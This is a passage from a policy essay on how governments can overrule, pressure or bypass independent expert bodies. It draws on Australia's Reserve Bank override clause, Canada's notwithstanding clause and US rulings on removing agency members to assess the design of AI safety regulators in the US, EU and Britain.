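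The review had cited a working paper on central bank independence to support repeal. The Australian Citizens Party objected in its submission that, according to the same paper, "the more, the better" was no longer an adequate rule now that central banks had become so powerful. Michele Bullock, the bank's governor at the time, left the matter to the government and Parliament.

The override clause survived because the government needed votes to pass its Reserve Bank bill. In talks with the opposition, the government had already offered to keep the clause, but the opposition still refused to back the bill because it feared the government would stack the new interest-rate board with its own appointees. Johnston, in *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, describes the deal with the Greens that got the bill through in November 2024. The Treasurer kept the override power but did not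 agree to the Greens' earlier demand that he use it to cut interest rates immediately.

The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* changes little of section 11. It repeals only the first subsection, which required the bank's boards to keep the government informed, and puts an updated version of that duty in a new section. Everything from the attempt to agree to the publication of three documents stays in force. The Act's numbering skips item 2 and Part 2, presumably because negotiators took clauses out.

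The Act, in force since 1 March 2025, also states that members of the new Monetary Policy Board are not subject to direction from anyone, including the government. Section 11 still overrides this, because the guarantee opens with the words "Subject to this Act".

Section 11 covers disputes about whether a policy is to "the greatest advantage of the people of Australia", which is a broader test than the new board's mandate. The board must set interest rates in the way it thinks best contributes to stable prices and full employment. On a plain reading, the government could object on the broader ground even if the board had done its job correctly. An AI law could produce the same result if it required a board to consider safety but let ministers overrule it in the national interest.

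### Idle or feared?

De Brouwer took 65 years without an override as a sign that Australia didn't need the clause. Hamilton replied that an unused power can still be an important check. Lohmann's model supports Hamilton in principle, since the government in it never has to use its override. But an irrelevant clause would also go unused. Telling an effective clause from an irrelevant one requires knowing whether the bank ever changed a decision because it expected an override, and none of the witnesses described such a case.

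Macfarlane's evidence suggests instead that governments are the ones who fear the clause. If so, the override cost is far above the moderate level that works best in Lohmann's model, and governments would use the clause only in a disaster. Events in 2024 fit this explanation. Interest rates were unpopular, an election was due within months, and a party whose votes the government needed was asking for an order, but the Treasurer refused. He may have agreed with the bank, though, so his refusal is only weak evidence about the cost.

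An override reserved for disasters is still worth having. Parliament could legislate in a crisis without section 11, as Yeaman and de Brouwer said. But the Coyne affair, which led to an improvised bill about one official's job, is a fair example of what Macfarlane feared. Australia had little to gain from repealing the clause, since no government had abused it.

But the people who saved the clause wanted it for different reasons. Macfarlane liked it because governments would almost never use it. Nick McKim, the Greens' Treasury spokesman, was relieved that the Treasurer would keep "the power to cut interest rates", and seemed to regard it as an ordinary tool of economic policy. If a party with McKim's view won office and voters did not mind, there might be little to deter the Treasurer from using the clause, even with no change to the law.

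### How the cost wore away in Canada

Something similar has happened to section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights that Canada added to its constitution in 1982. The section, known as the notwithstanding clause, allows Parliament or a provincial legislature to declare that a law applies despite certain Charter rights. The rights it can override include freedom of religion and expression, legal rights and equality, but not the right to vote. The Library of Parliament's *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* explains that the override lasts for a limited period, subject to renewal. The limit is five years, and no Canadian legislature can go longer than that without an election, so there is always an election before a renewal is due.

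Under Canada's Charter, the independent bodies subject to override are the courts. A legislature may invoke section 33 by ordinary majority in the original law, before any judge has reviewed it.

Quebec, which had not accepted the 1982 constitution, put the notwithstanding clause in every new law until 1985, according to LEAF (2025), a women's legal advocacy group. The government was overriding the Charter in protest, and many of the voters who might have punished it agreed with the protest. *The notwithstanding clause or how to avoid the Charter of Rights*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, counts over two dozen uses since 1982, nearly half of them from Quebec's campaign in the 1980s.

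Elsewhere the clause acquired a stigma, and legislatures used it only a handful of times from the late 1980s to 2018 (Mach, 2026, *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*). Recent use looks different. The table leaves out renewals and includes bills that failed.

| Year | Province | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Saskatchewan | Public money for non-Catholic pupils at Catholic schools | Became law |
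| 2018 | Ontario | A smaller city council for Toronto | Dropped after the province won in an appeal court |
| 2019 | Quebec | Religious symbols at work (Bill 21) | Became law |
| 2019–20 | New Brunswick | Compulsory vaccination of pupils | Failed |
| 2021 | Ontario | Political advertising by outside groups | Became law; the Supreme Court later struck down the limits under the right to vote |
| 2022 | Quebec | Use of French | Became law |
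| 2022 | Ontario | A school workers' strike | Abandoned after protests |
| 2023 | Saskatchewan | Pupils' names and pronouns | Became law |
| 2025 | Quebec | A wider ban on religious symbols (Bill 94) | Became law |
| 2025 | Alberta | A teachers' strike | Became law |
| 2025 | Alberta | Transgender youth | Became law |
| 2026 | Quebec | A further extension of the ban (Bill 9) | Became law |

Governments lost or abandoned three of the seven attempts up to 2022, but all five since then have become law. The numbers are small, but two strike laws illustrate the change. Ontario backed down from its strike law in 2022 after what LEAF calls major public protest. Three years later, Alberta invoked the clause to end a teachers' strike and kept the law. Koshan (2026), in *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta*, counts four invocations there, in two statutes, within a month. The two provinces differ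 in their politics and unions, so falling stigma is only part of the explanation.

Lydia Miljan, a political scientist who wrote a report on the notwithstanding clause for the Fraser Institute think tank, says it has become "more normalized" (Canadian HR Reporter's *Use of notwithstanding clause 'normalized as legitimate option' by government*). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group that defends the clause, argues that people have overstated how much using it hurts governments politically, since voters re-elected some governments that had used it repeatedly. Those governments may still have lost some votes over it, but other premiers could see that using the clause had not ended anyone's career.

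It also matters who bears the burden of an override. Bill 21 mostly affects religious minorities, especially Muslim women who wear a hijab, and the laws on pronouns and medical treatment affect a small number of young people. Neither group can swing many elections. An AI override that released a risky model would spread the danger thinly across the whole population, while the company and its employees would know exactly what they had gained. Voters could punish the government, but they might not notice the danger until something went wrong.

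Invoking the clause in advance makes it even easier politically to use, because voters don't hear a court's opinion first. Australia's Treasurer would have a similar advantage if the Treasurer could overrule the central bank before it had written its statement.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees in Quebec from wearing religious symbols at work. According to the court's own summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six of the seven judges held that Quebec had validly used the override in section 33. All seven struck down a requirement that members of the provincial legislature carry out their duties with their faces uncovered, because it infringed democratic rights, which section 33 cannot override.

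Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that three of the judges thought a legislature need only meet the clause's formal requirements, while three others thought it could not use the clause to extinguish a right permanently.

Four judges also said that a court may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while the override keeps it in force, though the declaration has no direct legal effect. Mach reports that Justice Andromache Karakatsanis wrote that such a declaration can help democracy by "informing citizens how their representatives have chosen to temporarily override rights". It would be roughly equivalent to the board's statement in Australia, but would come years after the override instead of alongside it. Shalini Konanur, a lawyer whose clinic intervened in the case, told Mach that the possibility of a declaration also gives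 campaigners a reason to sue when they cannot hope to have the law struck down.

The court issued no declaration about Bill 21. Three judges thought the court had no power to issue one. Justice Sheilah Martin thought it did, but saw no need because she would have struck down the main provisions on other grounds. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the point about declarations is binding because, on his reading, only one judge had to decide it directly. Nine judges, three of whom have not yet given a view, will hear an appeal about Saskatchewan's pronoun law in March 2027.

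For now, the five-year expiry remains the main check on Bill 21, though the expiry rule has worked unevenly across laws. Alberta let the override lapse on its 2000 law defining marriage as between a man and a woman. Quebec loosened its restrictions on English shop signs in 1993, when the override protecting them was about to expire. But the Quebec government that passed Bill 21 in 2019 won re-election and renewed the override in 2024. The next renewal is due in 2029. Joe Ortona, who chairs the school board that led the challenge, said in CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) that the fight would now move to legislators and elections. Quebec's current minority government gives him some hope.

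So the expiry works if power has changed hands or opinion has shifted, but otherwise renewal may be a formality. *We're notwithstanding for this*, a campaign page from the civil liberties group BCCLA, notes that Quebec extended the ban on religious symbols twice after renewing it.

### Pressure as a cheaper substitute

The United States has no formal override of its central bank, the Federal Reserve, and has a long history of the private pressure that Denniss warned of. Drechsel (2024) tried to measure the damage from this pressure in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*.

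He used archival records to count personal contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts in under six years, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years. A contact is not necessarily pressure, though. A president may call the chair because a bank is failing, and the bank's failure would also affect the economy.

To separate the two, Drechsel used Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election. White House tapes recorded some of this pressure. Drechsel put the contacts into a statistical model with prices, output and other economic data, in which each series depends on the recent past of all of them. Many versions of the model fit the data equally well. He kept those in which political pressure was the main reason contacts jumped while Nixon was pressing Burns, and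 used them to estimate the effects of political pressure in general.

He found that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8% in the long run without raising output. Inflation expectations react more strongly than they do to an ordinary cut in interest rates, as the theory of time inconsistency suggests.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The method relies heavily on one president and one decade, when price controls and an oil shock also affected prices. The study also can't show that a formal override would have helped. Nixon might have preferred a private word with Burns to a published order even if the law had allowed both, since the private word had so few drawbacks for him. Denniss's claim that an open procedure reduces secret pressure is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

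Appointments are another easy way for a government to influence the central bank. Australia's Treasurer appoints six of the nine members of the Monetary Policy Board, for up to five years at a time. Dismissing them is much harder, because the Treasurer needs grounds such as misbehaviour or incapacity. A government can therefore change the bank's decisions without issuing an order, by waiting for vacancies and filling them. The opposition feared this in 2024.

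An AI safety authority would probably be easier to pressure than a central bank. In the hypothetical case, the minister could call the board's chair a week before the ruling and mention next year's budget. The board might then accept a weaker test or a vaguer promise of safeguards, and the public would see only an approval. There might be no sign that the board had given in until there was an accident, whereas a central bank's concessions eventually show up in inflation figures.

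A legislature could make such calls riskier by requiring the board to publish a log of its contacts with ministers and their staff, including the subject of each one. Officials could evade the rule through informal conversations, but outsiders could at least count the contacts that were logged. Drechsel could do his study only because records of the presidents' meetings and calls had survived, and he counted most of those contacts decades after they took place, too late to protect anyone.

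## Who can overrule an AI safety body in the United States, the EU and Britain

A US president who disliked a ruling by an AI safety commission could almost certainly fire the commissioners who voted for it without publishing anything, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed a president to dismiss the members of a major independent agency at will. By comparison, Australia's Treasurer has to put three documents before Parliament to overrule the central bank. The problem in the EU and Britain is that their AI safety bodies are part of the institutions that would want to overrule them.

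| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | AI Office, in the European Commission | AI Security Institute, in the science ministry |
| Who can block one | Nobody under a law written for that purpose; the Commerce Department has used export controls | The Commission | Nobody under a law written for that purpose |
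| Who can reverse a block | The department that imposed it | The Commission, or the EU's courts | There is no block to reverse |
| By what act | Informal negotiation, in the one prominent case | A new decision or a court judgment | None |
| Visible cost | Low | Low, unless the dispute reaches court | None |

### Firing instead of overruling

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Its statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of those grounds, and told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

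Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had ruled against Franklin Roosevelt for dismissing an FTC commissioner in much the same way. Six of the nine justices overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove at will anyone who uses that power on his behalf. He said the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and judges their cases itself, or sues them for penalties. An authority that set release standards for AI models and decided which models met them would also be writing rules and judging cases.

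The ruling strictly covers only the FTC, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, goes further and concludes that presidents may now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will.

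Dismissing an agency's members can change what it decides without anyone overruling it. When Trump fired the two Democrats, the FTC was about to be split two against two, because its former chair had resigned and her replacement still needed the Senate's consent. Afterwards the two Republicans held all the votes. On 1 July 2026, two days after the ruling, the five-seat commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as displaced by federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

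Suppose the nine-member board in the invented case votes five to four to block the model. The president fires two of the five, and the remaining seven vote four to three to release it. Formally, the release is the board's own decision. If members expect to be fired for blocking a model, they may vote to release it without the president having to fire anyone.

In Lohmann's model, the government also overrules its central banker by dismissal, and it suffers a penalty for doing so. *Slaughter* removed most of the legal obstacles to dismissal, but the president would still face bad publicity and need Senate consent to fill the empty seats. A court could also ask the new majority to explain its reversal. That check probably works better for companies than for the public, because a company whose model is blocked has an obvious reason to sue, while people who fear a release would struggle to show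 a court that it had harmed them in particular.

Roberts argues that removal at will makes responsibility clearer. When officials use power badly, he writes, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that supposedly independent agencies often defer to Congress instead. He has a point, since a president who can replace the board can't easily disown its approvals. But voters can't punish a president for pressure they don't know about, and they are unlikely to learn of a threat of dismissal made in private.

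Congress has few ways to keep an override for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. Congress and presidents had written nearly 300 of these vetoes into statutes over the previous 50 years. To reverse an AI commission's ruling, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

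A commission would probably keep its powers even if its members lost their protection from removal, because the Supreme Court usually strikes out the removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute in place. But Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Congress would have created some of these agencies without independence. A legislature drafting an AI law could settle that question in advance by stating which powers the commission keeps if a court strikes down its members' protection. For example, the commission could keep its power to test models but lose its power to approve them.

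### Why the central bank is different

On the same day, five justices upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*. Roberts wrote that the Founders believed "monetary policy should not be subject to political interference", according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). In *Slaughter* he had pointed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that influenced monetary policy but were not fully under the president's control.

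An AI safety commission has no predecessor of that kind. Congress probably couldn't solve this by giving the Federal Reserve responsibility for AI either. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, describes the protection in *Cook* as narrow and says it remains unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have that protection.

The economic case for independence applies to an AI safety body as well as to a central bank, because a president may be as tempted to release a popular model before an election as to cut interest rates. But the constitutional case rests on history, so US law now accepts independence for the central bank and probably rejects it for an AI safety body.

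### A block without a procedure

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered limits on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without involving an independent body. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) says the order forced Anthropic to disable the model, perhaps because the company had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans. Officials lifted the order, and the limits on OpenAI's release, after informal negotiations.

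The Commerce Department both made the decision and reversed it. US export control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic may have fixed a real problem, officials may have overreacted to a minor one, or they may have wanted something else from the company. The negotiated ending makes these explanations hard to tell apart, so voters could not reward good judgement or punish bad judgement.

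The improvised approach let officials impose and lift the restrictions within about two months, which is useful when the evidence changes that fast. A US statute could allow the same speed without secrecy if, like Britain's central bank law, it let officials act at once but required them to publish their reasons within a month and again when they lift the restriction.

### A private board with a political supervisor

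Thomas's alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry while a government agency supervises it. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every developer of a frontier model would have to join. Because a president can now control any supervising agency, Thomas relies on the private board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

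Models would have to pass the organisation's safety tests before release. A company that lost a dispute over a violation could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The supervisor could change the outcome in several ways.

| Supervisor's power | Possible use in the invented case | Safeguard in Thomas's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approving rules | Refuse a stricter hacking test | Written reasons and judicial review |
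| Editing or writing rules | Loosen the release standard | Limits on subject matter, plus reasons and judicial review |
| Hearing appeals | Reverse the refusal for this company | A further appeal to a federal court |
| Approving the budget | Leave too little money for testing | A levy on computing providers, with limits fixed by statute |
| Vetoing new board members | Keep critics off the board | The board picks the candidates; the supervisor can only reject them |

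The president could still get the model released by telling the supervisor to allow the company's appeal. That would overturn the board's decision without removing any of its members.

Even so, this is an improvement on firing people, because the supervisor would have to issue a formal ruling that contradicts an expert board, much as Australia's Treasurer would have to issue an order. Thomas spells out the duty to give reasons for rulemaking, but a president who wanted one model released would use the appeal instead. The statute should therefore require the supervisor to publish reasons for rulings on appeals too, along with the board's case for refusing.

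The supervisor could also block a stricter rule by doing nothing. Thomas explains that courts don't allow a private body's rules to take effect until the government approves them. So if testers discovered a new danger, the old rule would stay in force until the supervisor acted. Requiring the supervisor to approve or reject each proposal by a deadline, and to give reasons, would at least make any delay visible.

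The president might still have power over the board. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), one of the precedents that Roberts cites, concerned an accounting oversight board that Congress had set up as a private nonprofit. The justices treated its members as government officers anyway and struck down part of their job protection. The SEC had appointed those members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own. But he suggests that the statute could name the first independent members, or that a committee including political representatives could select them. A challenger would probably start with that government role in appointments.

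Industry also has influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three former officials and policy specialists, compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. It also warns that public representatives can drift towards the companies over time as their own interests change. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, and Thomas wants a majority of independent members.

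He also wants every new independent member to win separate majorities of the industry members and the existing independent members. This should keep out people only the president likes, but it also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be tough on them. After a few rounds of appointments, the board's independent majority might include nobody inclined to refuse a model.

An override cost works well only when there is room for compromise, and the board would at least have that. It could order extra testing for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a company with a poor record.

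### Protecting the measurements

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman argues that AI governance combines two jobs, measuring how dangerous a model is and deciding what to do about it. Freedman would leave the decision to politicians and protect the facts behind it. Competing private testers, accredited by the government, would do much of the measuring and report to CAISI.

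Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of testing. Fathom has welcomed a House bill that would create a market for the testers.

He has some support from *Slaughter*. Roberts contrasts the power to sue companies with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", and Morgan Lewis reads this as a sign that courts may treat agencies with narrower functions differently. But the precedent Roberts quotes was about gathering information for Congress. CAISI works for the Commerce Secretary, so the passage gives its leadership little protection.

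The private testers have more protection, because an administration would have to pressure several of them at once. But Freedman says a tester that loses its independence should lose its accreditation. If CAISI decides when that has happened, an administration could threaten to withdraw accreditation from testers whose findings it dislikes. Congress could reduce the risk by specifying the grounds for withdrawal and letting testers appeal to a court.

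A company that pays for and chooses its own tester may look for a lenient one, and competition would then reward leniency instead of accuracy. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. They also note that evaluators now see models at a company's discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. If such an agreement stops a tester from publishing a warning, politicians can ignore it with little political risk.

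Published findings would serve the same purpose as the board's statement in Australia's law. But in Australia, the statement comes out only after the Treasurer acts. If a model may go on sale unless the president blocks it, a president can disregard a bad test result by doing nothing, and the press rarely covers inaction.

Congress could change the default so that a model that fails an accredited test stays off the market until a named official signs a release. That would leave the decision with politicians but require them to make it in public. It would also invite the objection that private testers were exercising government power, an objection Freedman's split is meant to avoid.

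Freedman hopes that Congress, the states and the public could all act on the same findings, so that no single administration could suppress them. That would depend partly on how far Congress lets states regulate AI. Measurement is also partly political, because the choice of which dangers to test for affects which models look safe.

### A promise nobody can enforce

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, a set of tentative notes, Sunstein (2026) proposes a federal commission, probably with five members. He thinks there is a good argument for making it independent but doubts that Congress has the constitutional authority to do so. The president could instead publicly promise to remove members only for cause. He accepts that nobody could enforce this promise but thinks it could still be important.

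The theory supports this idea more than one might expect. In the testing example with rare evidence shocks, an override cost of only 0.25 cuts the loss from 3.6 to 2.05. So a promise might be worth having even if breaking it would be only slightly embarrassing, though an override cost that low would not protect a board that can only say yes or no.

Trump fired Slaughter despite a statute and a 90-year-old precedent against doing so, which is discouraging for a personal promise backed by neither. A president might be more embarrassed to break his own word than to ignore a statute he considers unconstitutional, but only if people remember the promise. The promise would also lose its political force when that president left office, although senators could press each successor to repeat it.

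A president could also follow the wording of the promise while defeating its purpose. When Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, the governor in the Federal Reserve case, he said he had cause and cited an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. A court could examine whether a statute's grounds had been met, but no court would enforce a promise. To be useful, the promise would need to name someone to judge the cause. For instance, the president could promise to send the evidence to a panel of retired judges and publish their opinion before dismissing anyone. He could still ignore the panel, but newspapers could easily explain to readers what he had done.

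### Where the American proposals stand

All of these remain proposals. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a FINRA-style plan under the SEC and that the White House was reviewing it. Google had proposed that companies submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Thomas says only a statute can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Congress hadn't passed one by early December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

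Thomas thinks the president could set up a voluntary version sooner under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise cooperation among companies. A voluntary body would have even less protection than the one in his full plan, because companies could leave if they disliked a ruling and an administration opposed to the body could stop sponsoring it.

Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill that Fathom welcomed, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold Thomas proposes for membership. The bill provides for emergency orders as well as outside verification.

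The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. After the Hugging Face intrusion, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to her press release (carried by Targeted News Service). Ten days later it was still not out. The revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US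 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Lau and colleagues report that Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of it in November.

Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a veto, so the president would probably have to sign any law that made it harder for him to overrule an AI safety body. Even with his signature, an ordinary Act couldn't restore the protection that the Supreme Court has declared unconstitutional.

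### The EU: the Commission decides

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission assigns the work to its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, test a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

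The AI Office is a department of the Commission and has no independent board. Its officials may conclude that a model is too dangerous to sell, but commissioners have political authority over the decision and can reject that conclusion without a formal override. Outsiders might never learn of the disagreement.

A scientific panel of independent experts provides the main outside check. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing a board of national representatives. Article 90 does not require it to investigate, publish the alert or explain why it took no action.

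The panel can therefore issue alerts but can't block anything. Publishing each alert after a short delay, with the Commission's answer and without details that would help attackers, would make alerts harder to ignore, because a commissioner who dismissed one would have to defend that choice if something went wrong.

Unlike a national government, the European Commission doesn't depend on a single election to stay in office, and the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. But a government with a promising AI company can lobby them, as can a foreign government threatening tariffs. The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission but can't reverse an individual decision about an AI model. The EU's courts can annul such a decision. Parliament and the member states' governments can also change the law, though slowly, and can object when the Commission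 adjusts parts of it by delegated acts.

European law makes a fully independent AI agency difficult too. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's top court has limited how much discretion the institutions can hand to outside bodies. It relaxed this limit somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator restrict short selling in emergencies because the law set precise conditions and limited the regulator's discretion. An EU agency could probably block an AI model under similarly precise conditions. Its legal position would be weaker if it relied on a general instruction to keep AI safe, but precise conditions are hard to write for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

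### Britain: nothing to overrule yet

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it the power to demand access to a model or delay a release. It tests models with the companies' agreement and advises ministers and developers, who do not have to act on its findings.

In 2024 the British government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it hadn't introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. If the institute found the hacking ability in the invented case, it could warn the company and the minister, but the company could release the model anyway. The minister would have no decision to override, but could weaken the institute by cutting its budget or giving its staff other priorities.

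The institute has some informal influence. Companies may want its expertise, and a company that ignored a warning could suffer badly if the danger turned out to be real. But that risk gives the institute influence only if the warning is public, and because it depends on companies for access, it has a reason not to embarrass them.

Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*. Parliament could give an AI authority's members secure terms and let ministers overrule them only by a published order, as it did for the Bank of England. A later Parliament could repeal those protections with a simple majority.

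British ministers might be able to influence an AI safety body's decisions by replacing its chair, without repealing any law. In January 2025 they pushed out the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, a statutory regulator, because they wanted it to do more for economic growth. His interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers didn't overturn any of the authority's rulings, but its staff could see what they wanted from future ones.

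## Waivers and emergency orders for single cases

A government that wants one model released can grant an exception without overruling the safety board or replacing its chair. In the invented case, the minister could sign a waiver that lets the company sell this model to banks and power companies, leaving the board's release standard unchanged. An emergency order does the opposite, stopping one model while the ordinary rules still apply to everyone else.

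Exceptions are useful because news about a single model often arrives faster than anyone can rewrite a rule. Granting a waiver is also politically easier than overruling the board, because the minister doesn't have to argue that the board is wrong, only that this case is special, and nearly every case is special in some way.

### How exceptions wear away a rule

A government will use whichever exit costs it least. In the testing example with rare evidence shocks, the best override cost was 3.24, which gave an expected loss of 0.36. If the statute sets that cost but also lets ministers waive the testing period for a single model at a cost of 0.25, the board gives way much sooner, because it now has to worry about the waiver instead of the override. The expected loss rises to 2.05, even though the override clause is unchanged.

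Small risks also add up. If each waived model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, an official who looks at one application at a time may reasonably approve it. After 20 such approvals, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%, assuming the risks are independent, even though no official decided to accept that total risk. Each waiver also makes the next one harder to refuse, because other companies can ask why they should wait when a competitor did not.

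One example from outside AI is the No Child Left Behind Act, which required American states to bring every pupil up to standard in reading and maths by 2014. The target was unattainable, and from 2011 the Education Department offered waivers to states that adopted policies it favoured. More than 40 states got one. By the time Congress replaced the law in 2015, most of the country was following the department's conditions instead of the statute's.

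The department can be defended, since the target was unrealistic and Congress had failed to fix it. Frequent waivers may mean that officials are giving in to pressure or that the rule is wrong. A legislature could require the regulator to reconsider a rule once it has granted, say, five waivers from it in a year. Officials would then have to defend the rule or change it, instead of quietly working around it.

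### Four ways to loosen a rule

The table compares three existing waiver powers with one proposal. M-25-21 is a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget about how federal agencies use AI. Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The SANDBOX Act is a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025.

| | Who grants the waiver | Required finding | How long it lasts | Who is told |
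|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial assets and infrastructure | A limited period, while the normal assessment continues | The European Commission and the other member states |
| M-25-21 | The agency's own chief AI officer | Following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed limit | The budget office, within 30 days; the public, through a summary |
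| Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No fixed limit | Nobody outside the department, under the directive itself |
| SANDBOX Act | The agency that enforces the rule, or a White House official on appeal | Benefits outweigh the risks to health, safety, the economy and consumers | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Congress, through an annual report |

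Article 46 is the strictest of the four. It concerns high-risk systems, such as AI that helps to run a power grid or screens job applicants. These normally need a conformity assessment before sale, which is a check that they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The exception works as follows:

1. Someone sends the national authority a reasoned request.
2. The authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, even though the formal assessment isn't finished.
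3. It authorises the system for a limited time, in its own country only, and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the authorisation stands.
5. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the country and the company and then decides. If it finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

Article 46 lets a company start supplying a system before its assessment is finished, but the system must still meet the same standard, and an outside body can cancel the exception. Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route in an emergency, when they may start using a system and request authorisation afterwards. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced, which can eliminate a list of suspects but can't undo an arrest.

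M-25-21 relies much more on the agency. Its requirements for high-impact AI, which largely determines decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, include testing before use, assessing effects and monitoring afterwards. The chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a particular use, after a written assessment of that system in its context, and may revoke the waiver at any time. The same officer is also responsible for increasing the agency's use of AI. Nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver, although the budget office could pressure an agency whose reports it disliked.

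One of the permitted reasons is that following the practice would make people less safe, and outsiders could check the evidence for that. The other, that following the practice would unacceptably impede critical operations, is closer to inconvenience, and a busy agency could find many practices inconvenient.

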